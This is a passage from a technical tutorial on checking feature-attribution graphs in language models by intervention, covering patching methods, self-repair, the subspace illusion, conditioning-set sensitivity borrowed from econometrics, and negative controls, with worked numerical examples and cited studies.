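Here $T_A$ is the set of tokens in the source turn, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the source's activation at token $t$, and $\hat d_A$ is the source's decoder direction. The gradient $g_t$ measures how the target's pre-activation, averaged over the target's turn, changes with the residual stream at token $t$. For a turn-averaged feature, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the same at every token.

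The weight is an effect per token, because the sum is divided by the length of the source turn. Changing the source throughout a 100-token message would have about 100 times that effect. The transcript stays fixed, so an edge from the second turn to the tenth leaves out any influence on what the user and the model wrote in between.

Der and colleagues trained these SAEs at four layers of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test, they wrote a system prompt of 12 paragraphs and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. Each question raised the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution by only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points compared with a neutral request. In a 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense, they traced a chain of features from nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers, through attempts to override the model's safety rules, to the repetition.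 They assembled that chain by hand from a graph that still had about 1,300 nodes after pruning.

The main check covered 300 other conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns. Der and colleagues built three graphs for each conversation, one from turn-averaged features, one from ordinary features, and one from the features of a "nested" SAE trained on both turn averages and single tokens. They tested the 40 highest-weighted edges between layers in each graph by adding a unit vector along the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and recording the change in the target feature, for a total of 36,000 interventions.

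The direction of the change matched the sign of the edge in nearly 100% of cases on average, and in at least 95% on every graph. This is good evidence about the strongest edges, though it would be weaker if almost all of them were positive. It doesn't cover weak edges or the effect of removing a feature entirely.

Edge weights also correlated with the size of the measured effects. Ordinary features had the highest rank correlation, nested features had the highest linear correlation, and turn-averaged features did worse than ordinary ones. Even exact gradients would not produce a perfect correlation, because the test pushed every source by the same amount, whereas the edge weight includes the source's activation and is divided by the length of the source's turn.

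The correlations fell for all three types of feature as conversations grew longer. Der and colleagues attributed this to nonlinear effects that accumulate over longer sequences and that a gradient leaves out. The longest conversations tested, where the edges were least accurate, had six turns, fewer than half as many as the conversation they had traced by hand.

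## Checking a link by intervening on the source feature

An edge in an attribution graph is a calculation of how the target would change if the source feature had a different value. Researchers can check it by setting the source feature to that value and running the model again. What the result means depends on the value they choose and on which parts of the model they allow to change in response.

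On a single prompt, the experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the source, the target and everything that will later stay frozen.
2. Choose a new value $z'$ for the source, in place of its original value $z$.
3. Run the model again and add $(z' - z)\,d_s$ at the source's layer and token, where $d_s$ is the source's decoder vector.
4. Hold the chosen parts at their recorded values and let the rest respond.
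5. Subtract the target's old pre-activation from its new one.

Step 3 adds only the difference, so the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct stays unchanged. Some researchers instead replace the whole activation with the dictionary's edited reconstruction. They then need to compare the result with that of using the unedited reconstruction, or they will mistake the dictionary's errors for an effect of the source. Step 5 uses the pre-activation because further suppression doesn't change the activation of a target that is already off.

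### Choosing the new value

In the invented example for "The dogs that the woman sees", the plural-noun feature has an activation of 4. With attention frozen, each unit of that activation adds 0.75 to the target's input. The table shows how the result changes when the plural-noun feature is set to a new value.

| New value of the plural-noun feature | Change in the target's input |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3 |
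| 0.05, its average over ordinary text | −2.96 |
| 2, its average over prompts of which half have plural nouns | −1.5 |
| 0.2, its value in the same sentence with "dog" | −2.85 |
| −4, its original value with the sign reversed | −6 |

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's effect by noising, which replaces its value with the one it has on a second prompt. Their definition excludes zero and the mean because a component may never take those values in normal operation. This objection to zero is weaker for a sparse feature, which is zero on most tokens. The objection to the mean can be stronger. For example, if a feature has a value of 4 on half the nouns in the test prompts and 0 on the rest, its mean over nouns is 2, a value it doesn't have on any of them.

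Taking the value from a matched prompt makes the claim specific, because the two prompts differ only in the number of the noun. But the method can't detect the influence of a source feature that has the same value in both prompts. A feature that is active on any noun would appear to have no effect when "dog" replaces "dogs", even if the target feature depended on it.

Ameisen and colleagues often reversed the sign of a feature because setting it to zero changed the model's output too little. In the prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", setting a feature for saying "A" as the second letter to −1 times its original value had a minor effect on the output, but setting it to −5 times had a visible one. They suspect such large changes make up for parts of the mechanism that the edited features don't capture. An effect at −5 is therefore evidence that the feature can influence the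 output, but it doesn't measure how much the feature contributed at its original value.

### Choosing what may respond

The small graph from the discussion of attribution graphs shows what different patching methods measure. Feature $a$ directly adds 3 to the target $t$. It also activates feature $b$, which lowers $t$. The table gives the change in $t$ when a researcher sets $a$ to zero, assuming that $a$ writes only at its own layer.

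| Method | What can respond | Change in $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | everything downstream | −1.5 |
| Path patching, direct path | only $t$ | −3 |
| Path patching, path through $b$ | $b$, then $t$ | +1.5 |
| Constrained patching, range ending before $b$ | everything after the range | −1.5 |
| Constrained patching, range including $b$ | only what comes after $b$ | −3 |
| Iterative patching, range including $b$ | $b$, as the dictionary computes it, then the rest | −1.5 if the dictionary is accurate |

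*Activation patching* normally measures a total effect, while *path patching* restricts the change to a chosen route. To test the route from $a$ to $t$ through $b$, a researcher removes $a$ and records the new value of $b$. The researcher then inserts that value into the original run, with $a$ intact, and measures $t$.

The other two methods deal with a complication of cross-layer transcoders. A feature in layer 1 may write to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3, and in the real model, the layer 3 output may depend on the layer 2 output. If a researcher adds the feature's decoder vectors at both layers, layer 3 receives the added vector and also responds to the change in layer 2, which counts the effect twice.

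*Constrained patching*, the main method of Ameisen and colleagues, avoids this. It computes in advance what every MLP output in a range of layers should be after the edit and holds the outputs at those values. The model runs normally only after the end of the range. *Iterative patching* instead recomputes the dictionary's features layer by layer within the range. This includes the edit's knock-on effects on those features, but each round of encoding and decoding adds error.

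With constrained patching, the result can depend on which layer ends the patched range. A range that is too short leaves out some of what the source feature writes, and one that is too long freezes the mediators. In the main acronym experiment, Ameisen and colleagues chose for each group of features the range that suppressed the output most. Because the published effects are the largest of several, they are reasonable evidence that an effect exists but a poor guide to its typical size.

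### Estimating many interventions at once

Testing every possible source would take too many runs. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Attribution patching* adapts gradient times activation to a pair of prompts, using the difference between the source's two values:

$$\Delta T \approx (z' - z)\left.\frac{\partial T}{\partial z}\right|_{z}.$$

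Kramár and colleagues recommend using it to rank candidates and then patching the top ones for real.

#### Sparse Feature Circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues extended this from nodes to edges in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP layers. A residual-stream feature in one layer can influence one in the next layer directly, or through attention and MLP features that are nodes in the same graph. If the direct edge also included the indirect routes, the graph would count their influence twice.

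Suppose that raising stream feature $r_1$ by one unit raises stream feature $r_2$ by 0.9 in total. The same one-unit increase in $r_1$ also raises an MLP feature $m$ by 0.5, and each unit of $m$ raises $r_2$ by 0.8. The route through $m$ accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the direct part is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Without the subtraction, the graph would show a direct influence of 0.9 and another 0.4 through $m$, or 1.3 in total.

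The published edge weight also includes the target's effect on the model's output. If patching lowers $r_1$ by 4, $r_2$ changes by −4 × 0.5 = −2. If each unit of $r_2$ raises the output score by 2, the edge weight is −2 × 2 = −4. So a weak edge may mean that the source barely affects the target, or that the target barely affects the output. These weights can't be compared directly with those in an attribution graph, where edges into a feature are in units of that feature's pre-activation.

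#### Where the estimates go wrong

Kramár and colleagues found that saturated attention is one of two common reasons why attribution patching misses important nodes. Suppose a head gives "dogs" 99% of its attention, and patching the key on "dogs" would lower this to 50% by reducing the attention score by about 4.6. At 99%, the slope of the softmax is only 0.99 × 0.01, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 4.6 × 0.0099, or about 0.05. The real drop is 0.49. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and using a gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less computation than two additional runs.

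The other reason is that direct and indirect effects can cancel. If a source has a direct effect of +3 and an indirect effect of −2.5, its total effect is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 20%, that effect becomes −3 and the estimated total is zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the −2.5 leaves the +3. The average is useful for finding nodes to test, but it doesn't estimate the total effect because each pass holds a different set of mediators fixed.

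Solinsky and Pakhomov found that gradient screening missed important features in their study of grammatical number. For prompts such as "The man that the dog", they tested the 60 candidates with the strongest gradients and found only one plural-noun feature that changed the verb. Two other features, which they had found using different sentences, also had strong effects when patched on these prompts. Gradient screening also missed important embedding features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and they eventually patched all 16,384 embedding features in Gemma and all 32,768 in Llama.

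### Why direct edges almost always pass

An intervention can look like an independent check of an edge when it mostly repeats the calculation behind it. Ameisen and colleagues point this out about their own experiments. With attention frozen, changing the source by $z' - z$ adds the same decoder vectors to the stream, where the same encoder vector reads them. The result is close to that change times the edge's fixed weight,

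$$\Delta h_t = (z' - z)\,w_{s \to t},$$

which is what the edge already implied. They write that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed". When the patching range ends at the target's own layer, they consider confirmation guaranteed.

The false direct edge in the hand-built XOR network would also pass this test. Constrained patching over both layers would insert the first-layer features' contributions directly into the second layer's output, so the output would change as the graph implies.

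A real test must measure something the procedure doesn't fix in advance. If a graph links $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to an output token, inhibiting $A$ will almost automatically weaken $B$. Whether $C$ and the token also weaken depends on how the original model responds.

The results of such tests can contradict the prediction. With the "ends in 6" features reversed, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 to 36+59, which looks as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should give an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91. The first result supports the claim that these features feed into the last digit. The second is a reason to doubt the more detailed account of how the model computes that digit.

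Researchers can also test whether an effect is absent where the graph has no link. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one route through features for sport and another through features for Michael Jordan. Suppressing either group strongly reduced the score of "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other group. This result follows partly from the lack of direct edges between the groups, but other features could still have carried an effect from one to the other.

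### How well graphs predict the effects of ablation

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, using constrained patching over three layers starting at the feature's own. They measured how much each later feature changed relative to its original activation, and compared the size of that change with the influence score, which adds up all paths between two features without regard to sign. The average Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72.

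This is good evidence that pairs with high influence scores tend to have larger effects. It is weaker evidence for any particular link, for several reasons:

- Both quantities are absolute values, so a source that suppresses a target counts as a success even if the graph shows it exciting the target.
- A rank correlation can be high even when every predicted effect is ten times too large.
- The pairs include direct edges, which the procedure almost guarantees will agree.
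- Attention patterns stayed frozen, so the test leaves out any influence on where heads attend.
- Features that were off and came on after the ablation have no influence score to compare.

In a separate test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the whole rewritten model and in the original, again with attention frozen, and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer on, the resulting changes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 and an average normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of exactly 0.4, so these averages are consistent with changes that were about equally large and differed mainly in direction.

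The discrepancies grew over further layers. The direction became gradually less accurate, while the size could become badly wrong, perhaps because of the frozen normalisation. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they did slightly worse on this test. Per-layer transcoders were about as accurate in direction. They had less error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then accumulated slightly faster. Paths through many layers of a graph therefore deserve less confidence than short ones, whichever type of transcoder the graph uses.

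#### Pairwise ablations in an image generator

*DifFRACT* reports a test with fewer frozen parts, on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers selected the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They removed one feature at a time, at one position, by subtracting its contribution from an MLP output in the original model. Attention, normalisation and all later layers could change in response. They then measured the change in the pre-activation of each of the other 29 features.

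Each graph yields 870 ordered pairs of features. At most half of these pairs can show an effect, because influence can run in only one direction between any two features. The analysis dropped pairs whose predicted and measured effects were both essentially zero.

| Graphs | Mean Spearman correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 51 with an image feature as the target | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| 35 with a text feature as the target | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 |

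The image figure is close to the 0.72 reported by Ameisen and colleagues, even though this test let attention change in response to the intervention. The average doesn't show that the graphs for some targets ranked the effects poorly. The strongest links were the most reliable. Among weaker links, pairs with similar influence scores had effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. The test used absolute values, and the 86 targets came from the paper's case studies, so they are not a random sample.

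Expanding the graphs helped only a little. On 30 targets, tripling the number of features whose inputs the researchers traced raised the mean correlation from 0.66 to 0.69. The features that the search left out therefore don't seem to cause most of the disagreement. On two other image generators, the median correlations were 0.64 and 0.57, compared with 0.69 for image targets in the first model.

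*DifFRACT* also compares graphs with co-activation for choosing which features to intervene on. Image generators often draw a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature together with three others chosen by one of the two methods, and an annotator labelled the images without knowing which method had been used. Across eight prompts with 30 images each, suppressing features from the graph gave the requested colour 82% of the time and destroyed the object 14% of the time. Suppressing features that were often active together with "red" gave the requested colour 77% of the time and destroyed the object 22% of the time. The colour difference was not statistically significant, so the main advantage of the graph was less damage to the object.

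### Swapping singular and plural values

Solinsky and Pakhomov score a link by how much of a natural difference it explains. They take a pair of sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", and let $T_s$ and $T_p$ be the target's values in the singular and plural sentences. They then run the plural sentence with the source at its singular value, which gives the target a new value $T_{p \leftarrow s}$. The strength of the link is

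$$\frac{T_{p \leftarrow s} - T_p}{T_s - T_p}.$$

A strength of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and 1 means that the target moved all the way to its singular value. If the target is 5 in the plural sentence, 1 in the singular one and 2 after the swap, the strength is (2 − 5)/(1 − 5) = 0.75. The link from the plural-noun feature 0:mlp:134 to the plural-verb feature 5:attn:966 had an average strength of 0.75 in sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees". A reverse experiment put the plural value into the singular sentence.

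Everything downstream can respond to the swap, so the strength measures a total effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov keep a link if its average strength is above 0.2 in either direction. If the graph also contains an indirect route between the two features, they repeat the swap while restoring the intermediate features to their normal values, and delete the direct link if its strength falls below 0.2. Unlike constrained patching, this procedure can reject a direct link. But it misses a direct effect that an intermediate feature cancels, because the total effect fails the first test.

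Some of the important links are inhibitory. In Pythia-70m, plural nouns affected the verb mainly by suppressing an output feature that selects singular verbs by default. They also suppressed a feature that would otherwise suppress a plural-verb feature. A search based on co-activation would tend to miss both effects.

For the two larger models, Solinsky and Pakhomov report links from embedding features to the choice of verb rather than to other features. They score these links in the same way, but replace the target feature with a measure of the model's preference for singular verbs across 367 verb pairs. The table shows the strongest embedding feature in each model for sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees".

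| Model | Singular value put into the plural sentence | Plural value put into the singular sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In a linear network, the two columns would be equal. The difference matters more with several features. Eight embedding features in Pythia-70m passed the threshold on these sentences. The strengths for removing them one at a time add up to 3.6, while those for adding them one at a time add up to about 0.8, a pattern that resembles an AND gate. A strength of 0.64 therefore can't mean that one feature supplies 64% of the plural signal.

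### When attribution scores agree but interventions don't

Researchers sometimes treat agreement between several attribution methods as support for a link. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this assumption in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They then attributed each classifier's output to its features using SHAP (a widely used method based on Shapley values), integrated gradients and a simple gradient method.

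In one experiment, researchers increased each of 116 features on the last token and measured the change in GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". With the nonlinear classifier, the three attribution methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the signed effects were slightly negative and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Methods that make similar assumptions can thus agree and still be wrong about what a feature does.

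The experiment doesn't show that attribution graphs are this inaccurate. The scores explained a separate classifier, but the interventions tested GPT-2, which may use the features differently. An attribution graph uses the model's own weights. The study also measured effects on the output rather than on other features.

In a second experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the sentiment of sentences, either by adding a clearly positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence or by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They then tested whether attribution scores could identify the features whose activations had changed, using a measure on which chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Attribution scores alone are therefore not a reliable way to find which features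 a deleted word affected.

### When the intervention itself misleads

#### Self-repair and backup components

After an ablation, later parts of a model sometimes compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a clear case in 2022, in the GPT-2 small circuit for the "Mary and John" prompt. When they ablated the attention heads that normally copy "Mary", other heads did part of the copying instead.

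Rushing and Nanda showed in 2024 that normalisation also contributes, because removing a component can shorten the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

If a source adds 3 to the target and backup components replace 70% of that, ablating the source lowers the target by only 0.9. The 3 is the source's contribution on the original prompt, and the 0.9 is the net effect of removing it, which is the number someone needs to edit the feature. Researchers can recover the 3 by freezing the suspected backups, or they can ablate the backups together with the source and see whether the effect grows. Ameisen and colleagues warn that components that were inactive on the original prompt may also compensate, and these are hard to list in advance.

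For the same reason, a null result from a single ablation is weak evidence that there is no link. *DifFRACT* describes a text feature that is active on "dog" and suppresses cat features. Reversing it never turned a dog into a cat in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone did so once. Doing both at lower strength produced a cat in 13 of 36 images. Because the strengths differed, the joint test doesn't isolate the suppressor's contribution, but it shows that single interventions can miss an influence that appears in combination.

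#### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can put the model into a state that no ordinary text would cause. The target's response may then be weak evidence of how the model normally operates. The stop-sign experiment set features to −80 times their normal values, and with one method of choosing the features, this destroyed the object in 76% of images.

Intervening on a feature can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that feature for the task being studied. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that setting feature 4:mlp:961 to a high value on the last token strongly and consistently made Pythia-70m prefer plural verbs. But when they recorded the feature's ordinary values on phrases like "The dogs that the woman sees", it followed the number of the nearer noun, "woman", and not that of "dogs", which the next verb has to agree with. They concluded that the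 model doesn't use the feature for this kind of long-distance agreement.

The best protection is to use values that the source takes on matched prompts, as their swapping experiment does. When a larger change is necessary, researchers can test several sizes, starting small, and check that the effect grows steadily. For comparison, they can also make changes of the same size in random directions or to unrelated features. If these changes move the target just as much, the result is little evidence that the source has a specific influence on it.

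#### The subspace illusion

Patching only one direction of an activation can create an unnatural state, even when the patched value comes from a real prompt, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, but it doesn't affect anything later in the model. The second would activate the target, but it is 0 on all of these prompts. The model therefore doesn't use this activation to pass on whether a noun is singular or plural.

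A researcher now patches along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The plural activation (1, 0) has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, and the singular activation (−1, 0) has a component of $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Giving the singular activation the plural component adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had in neither sentence, and the target turns on. The patch used the unread coordinate to switch on this dormant one. The direction still appears to carry the plural signal, because it varies with number and patching it changes the target.

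Two checks expose the problem in this example. Patching the whole activation changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and leaves the target off. Patching each coordinate separately also has no effect. Makelov and colleagues also recommend removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read and checking whether the effect survives. Here the effect disappears, because the remaining coordinate is 0 in both sentences.

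Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would find reasonable. They attributed the cases Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. If they are right, a link that fails the check may still be real and is worth investigating further.

The risk is highest when researchers search for a direction by maximising its effect on the target. Dictionary training doesn't select directions this way, but researchers who patch thousands of features and keep the one with the largest effect reintroduce some of the same selection. A feature's decoder vector can also contain a dormant part that the reconstruction error normally cancels, and patching the feature while leaving the error fixed would activate that part. Researchers can test for this with one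 more run that patches the full activation at the same place, including the error.

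## Testing whether the result survives other conditioning sets

The measured influence between two features depends on what the researcher holds fixed, so a link deserves more trust if it keeps its sign and rough size under all the reasonable choices. But this comparison is informative only if the choices are all ways of answering the same question.

### A test in five steps

1. Write down the question before computing anything. It should name the source, the target, the prompts, and whether the claim is about prediction, a total effect, or a direct effect with named mediators held fixed.
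2. List the conditioning sets that could answer this question.
3. Recompute the result under each set, using the same prompts and units.
4. Report the lowest and highest values, any changes of sign, and any changes in how the candidate sources rank.
5. Run the same analysis on negative controls, which are cases where the link should be absent.

Step 2 is the most difficult. With recorded activations, every suitable conditioning set includes the confounders, and only sets for estimating a direct effect include mediators. For an intervention, the researcher lists what they freeze and at which values.

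Predictive claims are different because no conditioning set is wrong for them. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) defines Granger causality relative to an information set, meaning all the data already available for the forecast. Two different scores can therefore both be correct if they were computed with different sets.

The earlier worked example shows why the list matters. Its equations were $S = C + E$, $M = 0.5S + N$ and $T = -0.2S + 0.6M + C$, which give a total effect of $S$ on $T$ of 0.1 and a direct effect of −0.2.

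| Conditioning set | Slope of $T$ on $S$ | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.6 | neither effect, because it omits the confounder $C$ |
| $N$ | 0.6 | neither effect, for the same reason |
| $C$ | 0.1 | the total effect |
| $C$ and $N$ | 0.1 | the total effect |
| $M$ | 0.3 | neither effect |
| $C$ and $M$ | −0.2 | the direct effect |
| $M$ and $N$, with or without $C$ | undefined | nothing, because $M$ and $N$ together determine $S$ |

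The estimates from conditioning on {$C$} and {$C$, $N$} agree, as they should. The estimates from the empty set and {$N$} also agree, but both are wrong. $N$ is unrelated to the source, so adding it can't remove any confounding. Agreement is therefore evidence against confounding only if the sets would control for different confounders.

The values 0.1 and −0.2, on the other hand, are answers to different questions. Their difference is no sign of fragility, because raising $S$ has both effects. Something similar happens in real models. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built two attribution graphs for each prompt in Gemma 2 2B, one explaining the score of a linear probe for toxicity and the other explaining the next token. Each graph was right about its own target. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average probe score from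 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the top next token. Removing those found only in the token's graph changed the token every time but lowered the probe score by just 0.7.

Rankings can reverse even when the question seems fixed. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared an ordinary GPT-2 small with a version trained to resist small disturbances to its input, counting the connections needed to recover each model's performance on the "Mary and John" task. To recover 70% of it, the ordinary model needed 512 connections and the resistant model 1,000. At 85% both needed 1,000, and at 95% the ordinary model needed 16,000 and the resistant model 2,000. A study that reported only one level could have found either model's circuit to be smaller, depending on the level.

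### Precedents in economics

Economists faced this problem when they tried to explain why some countries grow faster than others. In a regression of growth on government spending, for example, the coefficient on spending depends on which other national characteristics the regression includes, and theory doesn't determine which ones to include. In the 1980s, Edward Leamer proposed *extreme bounds analysis*. The researcher keeps a few variables in every regression, adds doubtful ones in many combinations, and reports the lowest and highest estimates of the coefficient of interest, treating the result as fragile if the two have opposite signs.

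Ross Levine and David Renelt applied this in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (1992). Every regression included the investment rate, initial income, school enrolment and population growth, and they added up to three more variables at a time from a larger pool. They also widened the range of estimates by two standard errors at each end. Almost every variable that earlier studies had linked to growth was fragile, but the investment rate passed the test.

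Xavier Sala-i-Martin thought this test was too hard to pass, since a variable could fail because of one odd regression among thousands. In *I Just Ran Two Million Regressions* (1997), he looked instead at how much of the distribution of estimates lay on one side of zero. With a cutoff of 95%, 22 of 59 variables passed.

*Specification curves* extend the idea from control variables to every defensible choice in an analysis, such as how to measure the outcome and which cases to exclude. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published the method in 2020. They plot all the estimates in order of size and mark the choices behind each one in a panel underneath. The number of combinations grows quickly, and *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) covers 960 for a single study in computational social science and has to split the curve by machine-learning method and statistical test.

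None of these methods distinguishes a confounder from a mediator. Applied mechanically to the table above, extreme bounds analysis would give a range of −0.2 to 0.6 and classify the effect as fragile, although the total and direct effects are both exact. Under Sala-i-Martin's approach, five of the six defined slopes are positive, and their average is 0.25, which is neither the total nor the direct effect. If nobody had recorded $C$ or $M$, the only two possible slopes would both be 0.6, which would pass both tests but be wrong. These methods are useful only after the researcher has removed the conditioning sets that estimate something other than the effect of interest.

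Time-series studies have the same problem. *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) warns that individual links can depend on which variables the model includes, and on which of those variables it allows the others to affect. In an analysis of trade unions, the results depended on treating unemployment as a variable that could affect the others but not be affected by them.

#### A specification curve for a language model

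Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a large test of this kind on GPT-2 small and the "Mary and John" task. Following a plan fixed in advance, Mahale combined the options for seven choices in the search for a circuit, including the value given to ablated components. Every option came from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement that a company might file with a regulator, such as that the behaviour depends mainly on many components in early layers.

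Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it in late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Part of this instability came from circuit size, which the statements mentioned. When Mahale ignored size in the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate fell from 73% to 27%. Standardising only the evaluation metric lowered it from 73% to 59%, and standardising only the ablation value lowered it to 70%. Yet the combination of ablation value and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size. So what a researcher puts in place of the ablated components can greatly change a circuit while hardly affecting one summary of it.

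These percentages apply to one small model and one task. One evaluation metric is also heavily overrepresented among the surviving combinations, because the rule for selecting circuits discarded most of the results from the other three. The outcome was a statement about a whole circuit, and that statement could change even if an individual link between two features did not.

### Confounders that nobody recorded

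Recomputing a slope under every recorded set can't reveal a confounder that nobody recorded. But a researcher can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose the true equation is

$$T = \beta S + \gamma C + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is unrelated to $S$. If $C$ is missing, the regression fills it in with the best guess from $S$, which is $\delta S$, where $\delta$ is the slope of $C$ on $S$. Substituting this gives

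$$T = (\beta + \gamma\delta)\,S + \text{noise}.$$

The bias is therefore $\gamma\delta$, the confounder's effect on the target times its slope on the source. In the worked example, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = \mathrm{Cov}(C,S)/\mathrm{Var}(S) = 1/2$, so the bias is 0.5, which is the gap between the slopes with and without $C$ in the earlier table. The gap is the same when the regression includes $M$, because adding $M$ doesn't change $\delta$.

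It is hard to guess $\gamma$ and $\delta$ for an unknown variable, partly because they depend on its units. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett, in *Making sense of sensitivity* (2020), express the bias in shares of variance instead:

$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{\frac{R_T^2\, R_S^2}{1 - R_S^2}} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{sd}(T \text{ given } S \text{ and controls})}{\mathrm{sd}(S \text{ given controls})}.$$

Here $R_S^2$ is the share of the source's variance, after the recorded controls, that the missing confounder explains. $R_T^2$ is the corresponding share for the target, once the source is also known. The *robustness value* is the share that would reduce the slope to exactly zero if the confounder explained that much of both:

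$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right), \qquad f^2 = \frac{R^2}{1 - R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the target's remaining variance that the source explains.

For the slope of 0.6, $R^2$ is 0.456 and the robustness value is 59%. The confounder explains 50% of the variance in the source and 58% of the remaining variance in the target. Both are below 59%, so the true effect is smaller than 0.6 but still positive. The slope of 0.3, with $M$ in the regression, has a robustness value of 38%. Given $M$, the confounder explains 40% of the variance in the source and all of the remaining variance in the target, which is enough to reverse the sign.

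Researchers usually judge such values by comparing them with a variable they did record. If topic explains 5% of a source feature and 5% of a target, an unseen confounder that explains 38% of both may seem unlikely. This comparison is less reassuring in deterministic networks, because a missing variable can easily explain everything that remains of the target once a regression includes many controls. In that worst case, the confounder needs to explain only a share $R^2$ of the source to remove the effect. For the slope of 0.3, this share is 19%, which is the safer figure to report.

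The formulas assume a linear regression. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* explains that leaving out variables biases the coefficients and inflates the prediction errors, so a Granger score can end up too high or too low. Researchers can't tell which from the correlations among the recorded variables. Sensitivity analysis matters most for links that researchers haven't yet tested by intervention.

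### Negative controls

A negative control removes the supposed link but keeps as much else as possible. What it can rule out depends on what it keeps.

In the worked example, shuffling the source activations across all prompts would produce a slope of about zero. The observed slope of 0.6 is far above this, although most of it is due to confounding. A better control shuffles only among prompts with the same value of $C$. The expected slope is then 0.55, because the shuffled source still varies with the confounder. Only the remaining 0.05 comes from the source's own effect. The same method works with recorded confounders such as token identity or document topic.

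*Random features* should match the real source in layer, activation frequency and decoder vector length. The matching also has to suit the measure. Mahale compared discovered circuits with random ones of the same sizes. When Mahale compared circuits only within each size, the disagreement rate was 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. Without that restriction, the random circuits had seemed more stable, at 68% against 73%, because large random circuits touch every component in the model and so always produce the same statement.

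Random features can also steer a model almost as well as trained ones. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) links features in successive SAEs if both are active on the same prompts and their decoder vectors are similar, then uses the linked features to steer the model's behaviour. On a toxicity task in Gemma 2 2B, the full method lowered the toxicity score by 0.075. Replacing the trained SAE with a random projection still lowered it by 0.062, and dropping the requirement for similar decoder vectors lowered it by 0.088. In the other three combinations of model and task, the random version did not both reduce the target behaviour and keep the text fluent. The trained features therefore matter in most cases, but the toxicity result in Gemma is little evidence for the links.

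Researchers can repeat the test on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights, using the same text and a new dictionary trained on that network's activations. Links that still appear come from the text and the architecture, for example because the residual stream carries a signal upwards unchanged. This control is especially useful for predictive tests, because two features can respond to the same word even in an untrained network.

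Researchers also use positive controls, where they know the right answer, but these may be too easy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers built from known programs. In 99 of them, each component's effect was essentially independent of the state of the others, which is often untrue of trained models. A method whose results depend heavily on the conditioning set could therefore pass on most of these networks without anyone noticing the dependence.

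### What researchers have varied in networks

#### Pruning thresholds

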